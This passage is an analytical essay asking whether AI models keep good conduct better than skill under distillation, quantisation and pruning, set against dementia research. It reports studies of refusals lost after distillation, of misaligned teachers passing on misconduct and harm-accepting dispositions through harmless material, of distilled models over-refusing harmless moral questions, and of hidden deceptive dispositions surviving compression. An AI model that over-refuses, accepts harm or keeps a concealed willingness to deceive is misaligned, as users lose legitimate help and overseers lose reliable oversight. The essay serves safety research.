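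Even so, emergent misalignment is evidence against assuming that a model's good conduct is stored more securely than its skill. A small amount of training on one subject can change conduct across many others. This matters for compression because engineers often retrain a model after pruning it, and distillation is itself a form of training. Retraining a pruned model on careless or harmful examples could damage its conduct even if the pruning had not.

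## Distilled language models

Quantisation and pruning damage an existing model, whereas distillation trains a separate student model to imitate a teacher. The student is often a chat model that already has habits of helping and refusing from its own earlier training. If it treats users badly after distillation, it may have failed to learn the teacher's habits or it may have lost its own, and only the loss of its own habits is comparable to dementia.

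Researchers can compare a student model with its teacher to see what transferred, or with the student before distillation to see what the training overwrote.

### What the student sees

Engineers first choose a set of prompts, such as chemistry questions or requests to summarise a letter. The teacher answers them, or assigns probabilities to the words in existing answers. The student then predicts the same answers one token at a time, and a training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.

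If the engineers can read the teacher's probabilities, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) at each token is usually the sum of *p* log(*p*/*r*) over all possible next tokens, with *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *r* for the student's. Suppose a user has made a dubious request and the reply so far is "I". The teacher gives 0.7 to "can't", 0.2 to "can" and 0.1 to "would", while the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is

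0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.18

and it shrinks as the student's figures approach the teacher's.

Engineers who use another company's model often get only its text. They then train the student to give a high probability to each word the teacher wrote. If that word was "can't" and the student gave it a probability of 0.4, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. The loss would reach zero only if the student gave "can't" a probability of 1. A single answer does not show that the teacher also gave some probability to "can".

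The student trains only on the teacher's outputs, so it learns nothing directly about how the teacher would respond to prompts left out of the training set. If the chosen prompts are all about cooking and arithmetic, the training data will contain no examples of the teacher refusing a request.

Wang (2026) builds a general argument on this in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*. Training constrains only the outputs it compares, on the prompts it uses, so a student model can match its teacher there and differ elsewhere. Developers commonly show that the two models score about the same on a reported measure, such as accuracy in mathematics, and readers tend to infer that they are also about equal in other abilities that matter in use, such as knowing when to refuse. Wang cites a test of distilled programming models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62 per cent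 that accuracy scores had missed.

The argument shows that the inference is invalid, but not how often it leads to a false conclusion. The argument also applies in reverse, since a student model that matches its teacher's refusals may still lack the teacher's skill.

### Harmless tasks and lost refusals

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a student's conduct when the training material has nothing to do with safety. The study tested three pairs of chat models, each pair from a single family, with teachers of seven to nine billion weights and students of two or three billion. The students, which had already had safety training, were trained on about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. The loss gave equal weight to matching those answers and matching the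 teacher's probabilities.

The researchers also varied the prompt template, which is the formatting around the user's words. One version used a chat template, which adds markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and the other left those markers out. Every test in the table used the chat template, as products normally do. The first two rows for each model give the percentage of harmful requests it complied with.

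| Student and test | Before | Trained without markers | Trained with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama, usefulness score | 19.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma, usefulness score | 22.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
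| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen, usefulness score | 22.5 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

With the markers, every student model scored higher on usefulness and refused harmful requests less often. The usefulness score measures how closely a reply's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so it is a rough guide to competence. There is little doubt, however, that refusals fell.

Much of that loss did not come from the teacher. Budathoki and colleagues also trained the students on the same reference answers without a teacher. With the markers, Gemma then complied with 53.2 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests and Qwen with 41.7 per cent, slightly more than after distillation. On HarmBench, however, Llama complied with 22.5 per cent of requests without a teacher and 39.8 per cent with one.

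Leaving the markers out of training would be an easy remedy, and Budathoki and colleagues tentatively suggest it, but their further tests cast doubt on its safety. When they also left the markers out of the test, the students trained without them complied with far more of the SORRY-Bench requests than the original models did: 50.6 per cent against 35.2 for Llama, 41.0 against 19.9 for Gemma, and 57.7 against 44.9 for Qwen. Training without markers had damaged refusal, but the ordinary tests mostly did not detect the damage.

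The researchers also looked inside the models for the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests. In Gemma, training with the markers roughly halved the separation and turned the direction well away from the original (a similarity of 0.53, where 1 means no change). Without the markers, the similarity was 0.99. Training therefore changed more than the phrasing of replies, at least when the markers were present.

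### Copying a safer model's refusals

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make models safer by distilling refusals from a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. They trained three students on its answers to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, all meant to provoke unsafe replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other such prompts, some in languages missing from the training. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 per cent of the test prompts.

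| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers before (%) | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| After training on all the teacher's answers | 13.9 | 21.6 | 8.3 |
| After training on simple refusals only | 5.9 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics before (% correct) | 70.4 | 60.6 | 92.1 |
| After training on all the teacher's answers | 62.6 | 53.0 | 87.5 |
| After training on simple refusals only | 61.5 | 55.3 | 87.7 |

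Llama's small increase in unsafe answers did not recur when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training, but the other two models' increases did. Gemma had been nearly as safe as its teacher, and learning to imitate the teacher made it much less safe.

Zhang and colleagues partly blame the teacher's more sophisticated answers. An AI judge classed about a third of them as "boundary" cases, in which o1-mini engaged carefully with a sensitive subject instead of declining. The student learns from these answers without access to the judgement that kept them safe. A trainee pharmacist could make a similar mistake after seeing a colleague hand over strong painkillers but not seeing her check the prescription.

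Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, which fits this explanation. But a student model trained on little except refusals may refuse more requests of every kind, and a test made up of provocative prompts cannot distinguish that from good judgement.

The results for simple refusals also show why comparing conduct with skill after distillation can be misleading. Llama and Qwen improved in conduct and got worse at mathematics. The simpler explanation is that the researchers were teaching refusal and not mathematics, although the result would also fit the view that conduct is more durable than skill. Budathoki and colleagues found the opposite result when the training material exercised general helpfulness and contained no refusals.

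### Students that learn to reason

Many distilled models learn from a teacher's step-by-step reasoning. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared the averages of four such models, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, with those of ordinary chat models from the Qwen and Llama families.

| | Ordinary chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
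|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless moral question | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Judges a moral question correctly | 59.14% | 52.49% |
| Toxicity score, ordinary prompts | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Stereotyped answers, ordinary prompts | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Reveals private details after examples of refusing to | 22.36% | 5.12% |
| Reveals private details after examples of doing so | 96.53% | 49.70% |

The distilled models declined to judge moral questions about 60 times as often as the chat models. One such question was whether it was wrong to tell a scared little brother that the dentist was going to hurt. Yet the distilled models did much worse on requests designed to draw out harmful content, with a safety score of about 20 per cent, compared with 80 for the chat models. They seem to have been worse at telling when to refuse. They refused too much in one setting and too little in the other, which a simple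 rise or fall in good will can't explain.

The distilled models did better on other measures. Their toxicity barely changed, and they were much more careful with private information. Distillation also kept the chat models' toxicity lower than training directly on written reasoning, which raised the toxicity score to 41.93 per cent. But the comparison leaves out the teacher's scores, so it cannot show whether a student inherited its stereotypes from the teacher or acquired them some other way.

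Many developers release small and large models side by side and describe them in public reports called system cards. If a system card showed a small model lying more often than a large one, that would be evidence of loss in distillation only if the small model was the large one's student. Engineers may instead have trained the small model separately on different data, in which case it has not lost anything. DeepSeek labels its student models as distilled, but size alone does not show how a model was trained.

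Developers' tests may also leave out the conduct in question. Kini and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for eight models or model families, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the DeepSeek students. Five covered safety and three covered stereotyping, but none covered toxicity, privacy or moral judgement.

### Subliminal learning

In the experiments so far, conduct seems easy to lose. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from material that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They discard replies that contain anything except numbers, train the student on the rest, and ask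 it for its favourite animal. The student may answer "cat" much more often than it did before training.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains this by the weights that the two tasks share. The network that continues a list of numbers also answers questions about animals, so a change made for one task spills over into the other. A toy version shows why the student should move towards the teacher. Suppose that training shifts the teacher's answers about animals by *c*, and that a fraction *k* of any such change spills over, shifting its numbers by *kc*. The student then moves a small part of the way, *h*, towards those numbers. Its answers about animals shift by

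*k* × *hkc* = *hk*²*c*

Because *k*² cannot be negative, this shift has the same sign as *c*, whether the teacher learned to love cats or to hate them. But this assumes that teacher and student started from the same base model. If the student has a different base, its spillover is a different number, *k*′, and the shift becomes *hkk*′*c*, which could have either sign or be close to zero.

Experiments on different base models broadly fit this picture, though their results differ on whether the effect vanishes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no effect between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. After a Qwen student was trained on numbers from a tiger-loving OLMo teacher, the share of its answers naming tigers fell from 8.4 to 2.6 per cent. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher.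 A Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student did so in only a few per cent, but had never done so in 1,000 answers before training. The same paper reviews earlier work in which traits crossed between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust even when teacher and student share a base model. Most experiments on freely available models use LoRA, a form of training that needs less computation because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed best when the correction was neither very simple nor very complex, and not at all when they trained all the weights. The results also depended on the instructions given during the test. In one setting, a student named wolves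 50.4 per cent of the time under the standing instructions it had seen in training, but only 12.9 per cent of the time with no instructions. A trait that depends this heavily on instructions is a poor model of lasting character.

Transfer from teacher to student also depends on how far the student has been trained. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that transfer is weak in partly trained models and rises sharply later in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. A late-stage teacher generally influences a late-stage student more than it influences an early-stage one.

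It is also unclear how much of this is the transfer of a preference. Most studies use teachers that favor the animal in question, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these studies cannot distinguish a student that has learned to like owls from one that is only more likely to mention them. The difference would matter a great deal if the trait were kindness, because a model that often mentions kindness may not be kind.

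Skills can also pass in this way, but less completely in the one case with a clear figure. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher model learned a mathematical mapping that the student model did not know, and the student then trained on unrelated material from the teacher. The teacher's outputs accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the correct answers, and the student's for 38 per cent.

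Distillation can pass on bad conduct as well as good. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned teacher models passed on misconduct through harmless training material. Well-behaved teachers also restored good conduct in misaligned students, even when the training material resembled the data that had corrupted them. The teacher determined whether the student's conduct improved or worsened, and the material affected how much it changed.

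### Dispositions in ordinary answers

No company would distil a model just to produce number lists. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested something much closer to normal practice. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained smaller models with different bases on the correct answers.

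The student models were tested on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between achieving its objective and keeping people safe. Like the shock task for dementia patients, it measures how much gain a decision-maker will give up to prevent harm. The table shows how often each model chose to avoid harm.

| | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Difference (points) |
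|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Qwen3-32B) | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 |
| Student (Qwen2.5-7B) | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Student (Granite-4.1-8B) | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

The students learned both conduct and skill from their teachers, but came much closer to them in conduct. The Qwen students reproduced 88 per cent of the difference in conduct between their teachers, and the Granite students 75 per cent. The Qwen students answered 56 to 58 per cent of new science questions correctly, while their teachers scored about 74 per cent on the same benchmark, though the two sets of questions were not identical.

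This is the best evidence from distillation for the dementia argument, and it fits the version of premise 2 on which good will needs less capacity than competence. A model may learn to favour one of two conflicting options more easily than it learns physics. But the student models learned to accept harm as readily as to avoid it, so such a preference seems easy to learn whether it is good or bad.

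The leaning also looks more like general caution than concern for people, because students of the harm-avoiding teacher became less willing to pursue their objective even when only property was at risk. The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a teacher from the Mistral family, the effect was weaker, with almost no difference among the Granite students.

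To find what in a correct answer to a physics question could pass on a willingness to harm people, Tang and Yen looked for tokens at which the two teachers would have written different words. These made up about 2 per cent of the text and were often ordinary words, such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss shrank the difference between students by 29 per cent for Qwen and 59 per cent for Granite, with no significant change in skill. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect either.

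Tang and Yen's material contained no harmful requests or refusals, yet the disposition still passed to the student. This is discouraging for an approach Redwood Research has considered, filtering a teacher's outputs so that the student learns its skills without its bad motives. A plan to scheme may be harder to pass on than a mild preference, but filtering for visible misconduct would not have kept the student from acquiring this disposition.

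Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a similar effect for opinions. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers that favoured one social group over another, for example Democrats over Republicans. Three smaller models, two of them from other families, acquired these teachers' preferences from distillation material that contained no explicit opinion questions. The students were base models, which had not been trained as assistants and so had few settled habits to interfere with what they learned.

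### When conduct transfers better than skill

A student model is likely to inherit its teacher's conduct more fully than its skill when that conduct is a simple tendency that affects many of the teacher's word choices, and when the student is too small to master everything the teacher can do. It helps if the two share a base model, and probably also if the student has no strong habits of its own. Under these conditions, the student would tend to share its teacher's kindness or callousness but be less able.

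Training a well-behaved chat model on harmless tasks favors skill over refusal. The training data exercises the skill thousands of times but never calls for a refusal, so the model's existing tendency to refuse can weaken without increasing the loss. Using the same format in training and in use seems to worsen this effect.

Conduct that depends on judgement is harder to pass on in either case. A student model can pick up a general reluctance to cause harm from its teacher's choice of words, but o1-mini's careful answers did not teach Gemma which requests to refuse. To learn that, the student would probably need to see pairs of similar requests that the teacher treated differently, such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose to avoid giving it and a man asking about the same dose to poison his wife.

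## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Some compressed models lost skill but still behaved well, much as some people with Alzheimer's disease stay kind while their intellect declines. But the two results could have unrelated causes. Patients are evidence about models only if whatever keeps a patient kind has a counterpart in the model.

### What an analogy needs

The philosopher Mary Hesse made this demand more precise in 1966. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes her conditions for analogies in science, two of which matter here. The first is that, in the case the argument starts from, the features both cases share must be causally connected to the further feature the argument carries over. The second is that the other case must not be known to lack the properties on which that connection depends. Physicists once developed the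 theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. Hesse thought the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

Under Paul Bartha's 2010 account, anyone making an argument by analogy has to spell out the connection in the first case, because it determines which features are critical. The connection need not be causal, and may be a mathematical proof or a strong statistical link. The argument fails if the second case lacks a critical feature. Counting other resemblances doesn't help. Brains and language models both have many connected units and learn by changing the strength of the connections, but that similarity matters only if it is why Edith stayed kind.

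An analogy can sometimes support a prediction even when the cause is unknown. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. He guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, since it attracted electricity. The dementia argument can't rest in the same way on the observation that kindness outlasts intellect in people, because bvFTD is an exception. A defender of the argument needs to explain why Alzheimer's disease is different.

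John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general rule justifies analogies, and thinks each one depends on particular facts that hold in both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that they were mountains. He was right because light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on earth. The dementia argument would need a similar fact about how learned systems hold their dispositions. A researcher who had established such a fact about models might no longer need the evidence from patients, though it could still have helped her decide what to investigate.

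### Spared regions

The best-supported explanation for why kindness lasts in people with Alzheimer's disease is that, early on, the disease mostly damages parts of the brain other than those that support kindness. *Resting state functional connectivity differences between behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's* lists the hippocampus and several regions towards the back of the brain as typical sites of Alzheimer's damage. Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia mostly affects the frontal lobes, the anterior cingulate cortex and the nearby insula.

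These regions belong to different networks. The default network is active when people remember or let their minds wander, the control network helps with planning and attention, and the salience network responds to events that matter emotionally. *Distinct network topology in Alzheimer's disease and behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* compared brain scans from 50 people with Alzheimer's disease, 14 with bvFTD and 47 healthy people. Alzheimer's disease weakened the integration of the default and control networks, while bvFTD disrupted the salience network. *Association Between Social Cognition Changes and Resting State Functional Connectivity* describes an earlier comparison in which Alzheimer's disease weakened the default network and strengthened the salience network, while bvFTD did the opposite.

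Doctors diagnose bvFTD partly by misconduct, so some of the difference in behaviour between it and Alzheimer's disease comes from how it is diagnosed. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* largely avoids this problem because brain tissue examination confirmed the diagnosis in all 220 of its Swedish patients. Even so, criminal behaviour was more common in the patients with FTD than in those with Alzheimer's. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* reports rates of 42 per cent in FTD and 14.9 per cent in Alzheimer's.

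In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave moral dilemmas to people with damage only to the hippocampus. These patients approved of harming one person for the greater good less often than healthy people did, and skin measurements showed stronger emotional arousal. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has the opposite effect on such choices. So damage that severely impairs memory can leave a person more averse to harm than other people, and perhaps more averse than before.

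Alzheimer's does not completely spare moral character, since patients also get worse at recognising what others feel, as *Deficits in emotion processing in Alzheimer's disease* found. That may be one reason relatives report some loss of kindness, though they report a greater loss of competence.

If location is the explanation, there is no reason to expect good conduct to outlast skill in compressed models generally, and whether it does should depend on which parts of the model each method damages. Location does matter for other abilities. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) used a language model that divides its work among many sub-networks, or "experts". Damaging chosen experts reproduced the speech patterns of two human language disorders, Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that often makes little sense).

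Some evidence also suggests that quantisation does more damage to the parts of a model that matter for safety. Kadadekar identified the neurons (small computing units) whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In the AWQ and GPTQ versions, these neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others. However, this extra error appeared in quantised models generally, whether or not they lost their refusals. The internal direction associated with refusal also hardly moved, with a similarity above 0.97 in every quantised version. The extra error therefore shows that the damage was uneven, but not that this unevenness caused the lost refusals.

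The dementia argument fails Hesse's conditions if moral character survives only because the disease usually starts outside the brain regions it depends on, since nothing in compression corresponds to that. Engineers could create a counterpart by protecting the layers that refusal depends on. But the model's conduct would then last because they protected it, and they could have protected its arithmetic instead.

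### Old habits

In 1881 the French psychologist Théodule Ribot proposed that people who lose memories are more likely to lose recent ones than old ones. Ribot's law does not fit every patient, but it fits a grandfather who forgets this morning's visitor and can still describe his first classroom. Reisberg's retrogenesis hypothesis makes a similar claim about abilities, that people with Alzheimer's disease lose them in roughly the reverse of the order in which they acquired them. *Does p-tau217 play a physiological reparative role in neonates and neurodegenerative diseases?* describes patients losing abstract thinking first, then the basic tasks that children learn, and finally walking and speaking. It cites a comparison of brain activity in 510 older adults and 696 children, in which decline mirrored development in reverse.

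Habits can last in a similar way. According to *Embodiment and personal identity in dementia*, patients can use a toothbrush or cutlery long after forgetting what these objects are called, and musicians often keep their skills for a long time. Patients can also learn to waltz without remembering the lessons. If courtesy works like this, a woman who has spent sixty years asking her guests whether they are warm enough may still ask when she no longer knows who they are.

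If long practice helps good habits survive dementia, it should also preserve bad ones, such as constantly interrupting a spouse. Retrogenesis, the idea that dementia reverses childhood development, also has mixed implications for kindness. Small children comfort people who cry, but they also snatch toys, and they learn tact much later. A patient who regressed in this way might become affectionate, tactless and grabby.

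The Swiss patient with bvFTD began insulting his children despite decades of practice at ordinary decency. Location may also partly explain retrogenesis. *Developmental brain programmes and biomarker activation in Alzheimer's disease* notes that the disease preferentially affects regions that mature late, such as the hippocampus and the association cortices, which combine information from other areas. Skills that depend on those regions would then be lost early because of where the damage occurs, regardless of when they were learned.

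For models, a last-in, first-out rule predicts nearly the reverse of what the dementia argument concludes. A chat model first learns language and general knowledge from an enormous amount of text. Engineers then train it, usually on far less material, to be a helpful assistant and refuse dangerous requests. Under this rule, a compressed model should lose its ability to refuse before it loses general knowledge and fluency.

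Some results fit the analogy. Rounding removed most refusals from a few models that still wrote as well as before, and training on harmless tasks weakened refusal in distilled student models. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) argues that pruning the smallest weights destabilises safety because alignment depends on many of them. But models that lost whole layers kept their ability to refuse much better than their ability to do mathematics, although they had probably learned to refuse later.

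In *Neural Erosion*, Alexos, Tsai and colleagues (2024) imitated a progressive disease more directly. They removed connections or neurons from LLaMA 2, or added random noise, and gave the damaged model IQ tests. It lost its mathematical ability first, then its language ability, and also became less able to understand the questions. The order could be because the model had been trained on more language than mathematics. It could equally be because one error ruins a calculation, while a sentence with a slightly odd word still makes sense.

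The text a model first learns from contains cruelty, fraud and revenge as well as people comforting their children and apologising to their friends. A defender of the analogy could trace the model's good will to this early training, but if age protects what the model learned there, it protects the bad along with the good. Experiments with insecure code show how easily narrow training can bring out bad conduct.

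### How little kindness demands

Kindness might need less memory and planning than most of the abilities dementia takes away. Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., could not form lasting new memories after the surgeon William Scoville removed much of his hippocampus in 1953. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin describing him as altruistic and courteous, with high moral standards for his own conduct. When asked about Scoville, he told her, "What he learned about me helped others too, I'm glad about that."

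H.M. is one man, and another study found less evidence that empathy survives memory loss. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* used a note meant to arouse empathy in two people with damage to the hippocampus, who then played a game in which they could give money to an opponent. Healthy people gave $4.14 on average after neutral material and $5.71 after the note. One patient gave $4 both times, and the other gave $6.

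The first patient gave about as much as healthy people ordinarily did, and the second gave slightly more than healthy people did even after the note. But neither seems to have responded more strongly to somebody in particular need. With two patients this is only a hint, but it fits what people with amnesia report about their friendships. According to *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, they make only a few close new friends in the decades after their injury and have less to do with their neighbours. It is hard to look after a new neighbour if you can't remember her name or that her husband is in hospital.

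A general wish to treat people well may require little memory, while caring about a particular person over several years requires much more. This fits Franklin-Hall and Jaworska's view that love requires some understanding but not detailed recall. The claim is compatible with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) only if damage to particular brain regions can destroy even kindness that requires little memory.

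If good conduct survives because it demands little, compressed models should keep simple good conduct longer than difficult skills, but lose conduct that takes judgement along with those skills. This explanation fits the results so far most closely. Models with layers removed lost the ability to do mathematics before they stopped refusing harmful requests. Distilled students matched their teachers more closely in their willingness to accept harm than in science. But the students also failed to learn which sensitive requests they could safely answer, which takes judgement.

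Quantisation fits the analogy less well. One small Llama model lost most of its refusals when quantised, while its text quality held up. If refusing plainly harmful requests takes less capacity than writing a good answer, the refusals should have survived too. Perhaps refusal takes little capacity, but the model stores it in a way that is easily damaged.

### Copies and shared parts

Even when two abilities demand equal capacity, one may survive damage better because the system keeps spare copies of it. Suppose that damage destroys each stored element with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A system holds a disposition in five copies, one element each, and any one copy is enough. The disposition disappears only if all five elements do, so it survives with probability

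1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998

A skill needs five different elements, and the system has only one copy of each. All five have to survive, which happens with probability

0.7⁵ = 0.17

The disposition is almost certain to last, and the skill probably won't. Part of the difference is that the disposition needs only one element. With a single copy of that element, the disposition would survive with probability 0.7. Four more copies raise that to 0.998.

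Now suppose that the five copies all act through one shared part, like five alarm bells wired to a single battery. If damage destroys only the battery, none of the bells can ring. In the same way, damage to only the shared part would remove the disposition but leave the skill and its five elements intact. BvFTD could work this way if kindness has many sources in the brain but they all depend on the salience network to produce concern.

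This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the disposition is good. Five copies of a grudge would last exactly as well as five copies of kindness. A recipe stored in five copies would be more likely to survive than kindness that needed five separate elements.

Rounding calls for a different calculation, because it shifts every weight a little and usually destroys none. Suppose that the strength of a disposition is the average of five copies, and that rounding shifts each by a typical amount *e*. If the shifts are independent, they partly cancel, and the average typically moves by

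*e* ÷ √5 ≈ 0.45*e*

But if all five shift in the same direction, the average moves by the full *e*, and the spare copies don't help. In the experiment that compared real rounding errors with random ones, the random errors hardly changed refusal on average, while the real ones pushed it in a consistent direction, which looks more like all five shifting together.

Other evidence also suggests that refusal depends on a shared part. Researchers have traced it to a short run of layers, and a precise edit to the weights can remove most of it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that ordinary disturbances such as quantisation, noise or hardware faults may be enough to weaken a model's safety. Refusal is only one part of good conduct, though, and a preference for keeping people safe may be more widely spread. Distilled models picked up such a preference from correct answers to science questions, which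 suggests that it had affected many of the teacher's word choices. But one preference can affect many words through a single shared part, so this result doesn't show that the preference itself is widely spread.

### What relatives hope to see

Tolea and Galvin found that relatives rated patients as less agreeable than patients rated themselves. Relatives might report lasting kindness because they believe in a good true self and expect to see it, but if that were the main explanation, their ratings should be higher than the patients' own. Relatives and patients also agreed less about this trait in established dementia (0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement) than in the whole sample (0.49), so opinions about kindness seem least reliable for the patients who matter most to the argument.

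Relatives' ratings could be lowered by exhaustion or raised by hope. Simone, McKniff and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Caregiver Burden and Mood Symptoms on Informant‐Reported Functional Abilities*, say that researchers know little about how relatives' depression, anxiety and burden affect their reports. Their study concerns everyday abilities such as managing money, which are easier to observe than kindness. A daughter can check whether her father paid the electricity bill, but has to infer whether he was sorry to see her tired.

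*Elevated emotional contagion in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* studied mice with a genetic alteration that produces features of the disease. At 11 months, they remembered a frightening experience poorly but froze more than ordinary mice when they saw another mouse suffer. Relatives' hopes can't explain this result, so the heightened reaction to distress in human patients is probably not just something relatives imagine. But freezing doesn't help the mouse in pain, so the experiment supports lasting emotion and not lasting good will.

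In models, the same bias would lead people who liked the original to find the compressed version just as well-meaning, even though a test unaffected by their hopes would not confirm it. Some quantised models fit this description. They still wrote good answers after losing many of their refusals, so a developer who chatted with one about holiday plans might notice nothing wrong. Hope can't explain the refusal results for models with missing layers, though, because a program counted the refusals.

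### Fewer chances to do harm

Dementia can leave patients physically unable to commit crimes such as car theft. *Criminal minds in dementia* found that criminal behaviour among people with dementia eventually falls below the rate in the general population. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* reports that people with late Alzheimer's disease often cannot commit any crime that takes coordination.

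The Finnish register study *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline* suggests several other reasons why crime declines after diagnosis, including moves into care and the loss of driving licences and firearms. Most of the recorded crimes were minor, such as traffic and property offences, and people who no longer drive can't get speeding tickets. Patients who committed no crimes after diagnosis also died sooner. Among Alzheimer's patients with no criminal record before diagnosis, about 14 per cent of those who committed no crimes afterwards survived for ten years, compared with 45 per cent of those who did. The researchers think that more advanced disease may have both prevented crime and shortened lives. The offenders also had more time to commit crimes because they lived longer.

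Frailty can therefore make a patient look gentler than he is. But it cannot explain active kindness, such as Edith's warmth to her family, because losing the strength to hit somebody does not make a person affectionate.

A pruned model can become harmless through incapacity too, as some did when they wrote incoherent text instead of harmful answers. But a quantised model usually keeps enough skill to write a convincing threat, so its loss of skill offers little protection if it has also lost the tendency to refuse.

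### Differences that remain

Even a good explanation of why kindness lasts would leave important differences between patients and models. One is how people know the good will was there. Developers infer a model's good will from tests they wrote. A husband who describes his wife as kind may be thinking of sacrifices he saw her make when nobody was testing her, such as the year she nursed his mother or the time she lent money to a friend and never mentioned it again.

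In some ways, developers have better evidence than the husband of a woman with dementia, because they can test the original model alongside the compressed one, while he can't bring back his wife as she was ten years ago. This comparison can show whether compression changed the model, but not whether the original cared about anyone, because a model that had learned only to pass the tests could give the same answers before and after compression.

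Another difference is that human concern depends on emotion and the body. The patients with hippocampal damage who refused to harm one person for the sake of several also had an emotional response that could be measured in their skin. *Differences and Similarities in Empathy Deficit and Its Neural Basis* reports that the insula helps people predict what others will feel. In Alzheimer's disease, connections within the salience network tend to grow stronger, and *Heightened emotion processing as a compensatory mechanism in persons with Alzheimer's disease* links this to closer attention to emotional events. A language model has no body, and nothing in quantisation resembles this heightening of emotion.

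A defender of the analogy can point out that good will is a stable motive, and that a motive might not need bodily feeling. Kant thought the most admirable help came from a man too sad to feel any sympathy. If some internal pattern reliably steers a model towards people's good, perhaps that is enough. Even so, the defender has to give up part of the analogy. If Edith stayed warm partly because the disease left her emotions intact or intensified them, her warmth is no reason to expect the same of a system whose motives work differently.

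Compression and dementia can also preserve bad dispositions. In the Finnish study, most Alzheimer's patients who had offended in the four years before diagnosis stopped, but about 8 per cent offended again in the four years after it. Only 0.8 per cent of the other patients offended for the first time in those later years. An offence in the last year before diagnosis was the best predictor of further crime, so the disease may account for part of this persistence.

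The defender can accept all of this, because the argument assumes that the original model was good. Engineers might also use compression to remove bad dispositions. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) started with a model that gave unsafe answers 22.8 per cent of the time and scored 8.07 for usefulness. Removing 3 per cent of its weights uniformly in one pass made it somewhat safer but cut its usefulness score to 2.70. Searching step by step for the weights to remove gave a better balance of safety and usefulness. But this works only for faults that engineers know about. If a model had a hidden willingness to deceive, the durability of its dispositions would be harmful, because that willingness could survive compression.

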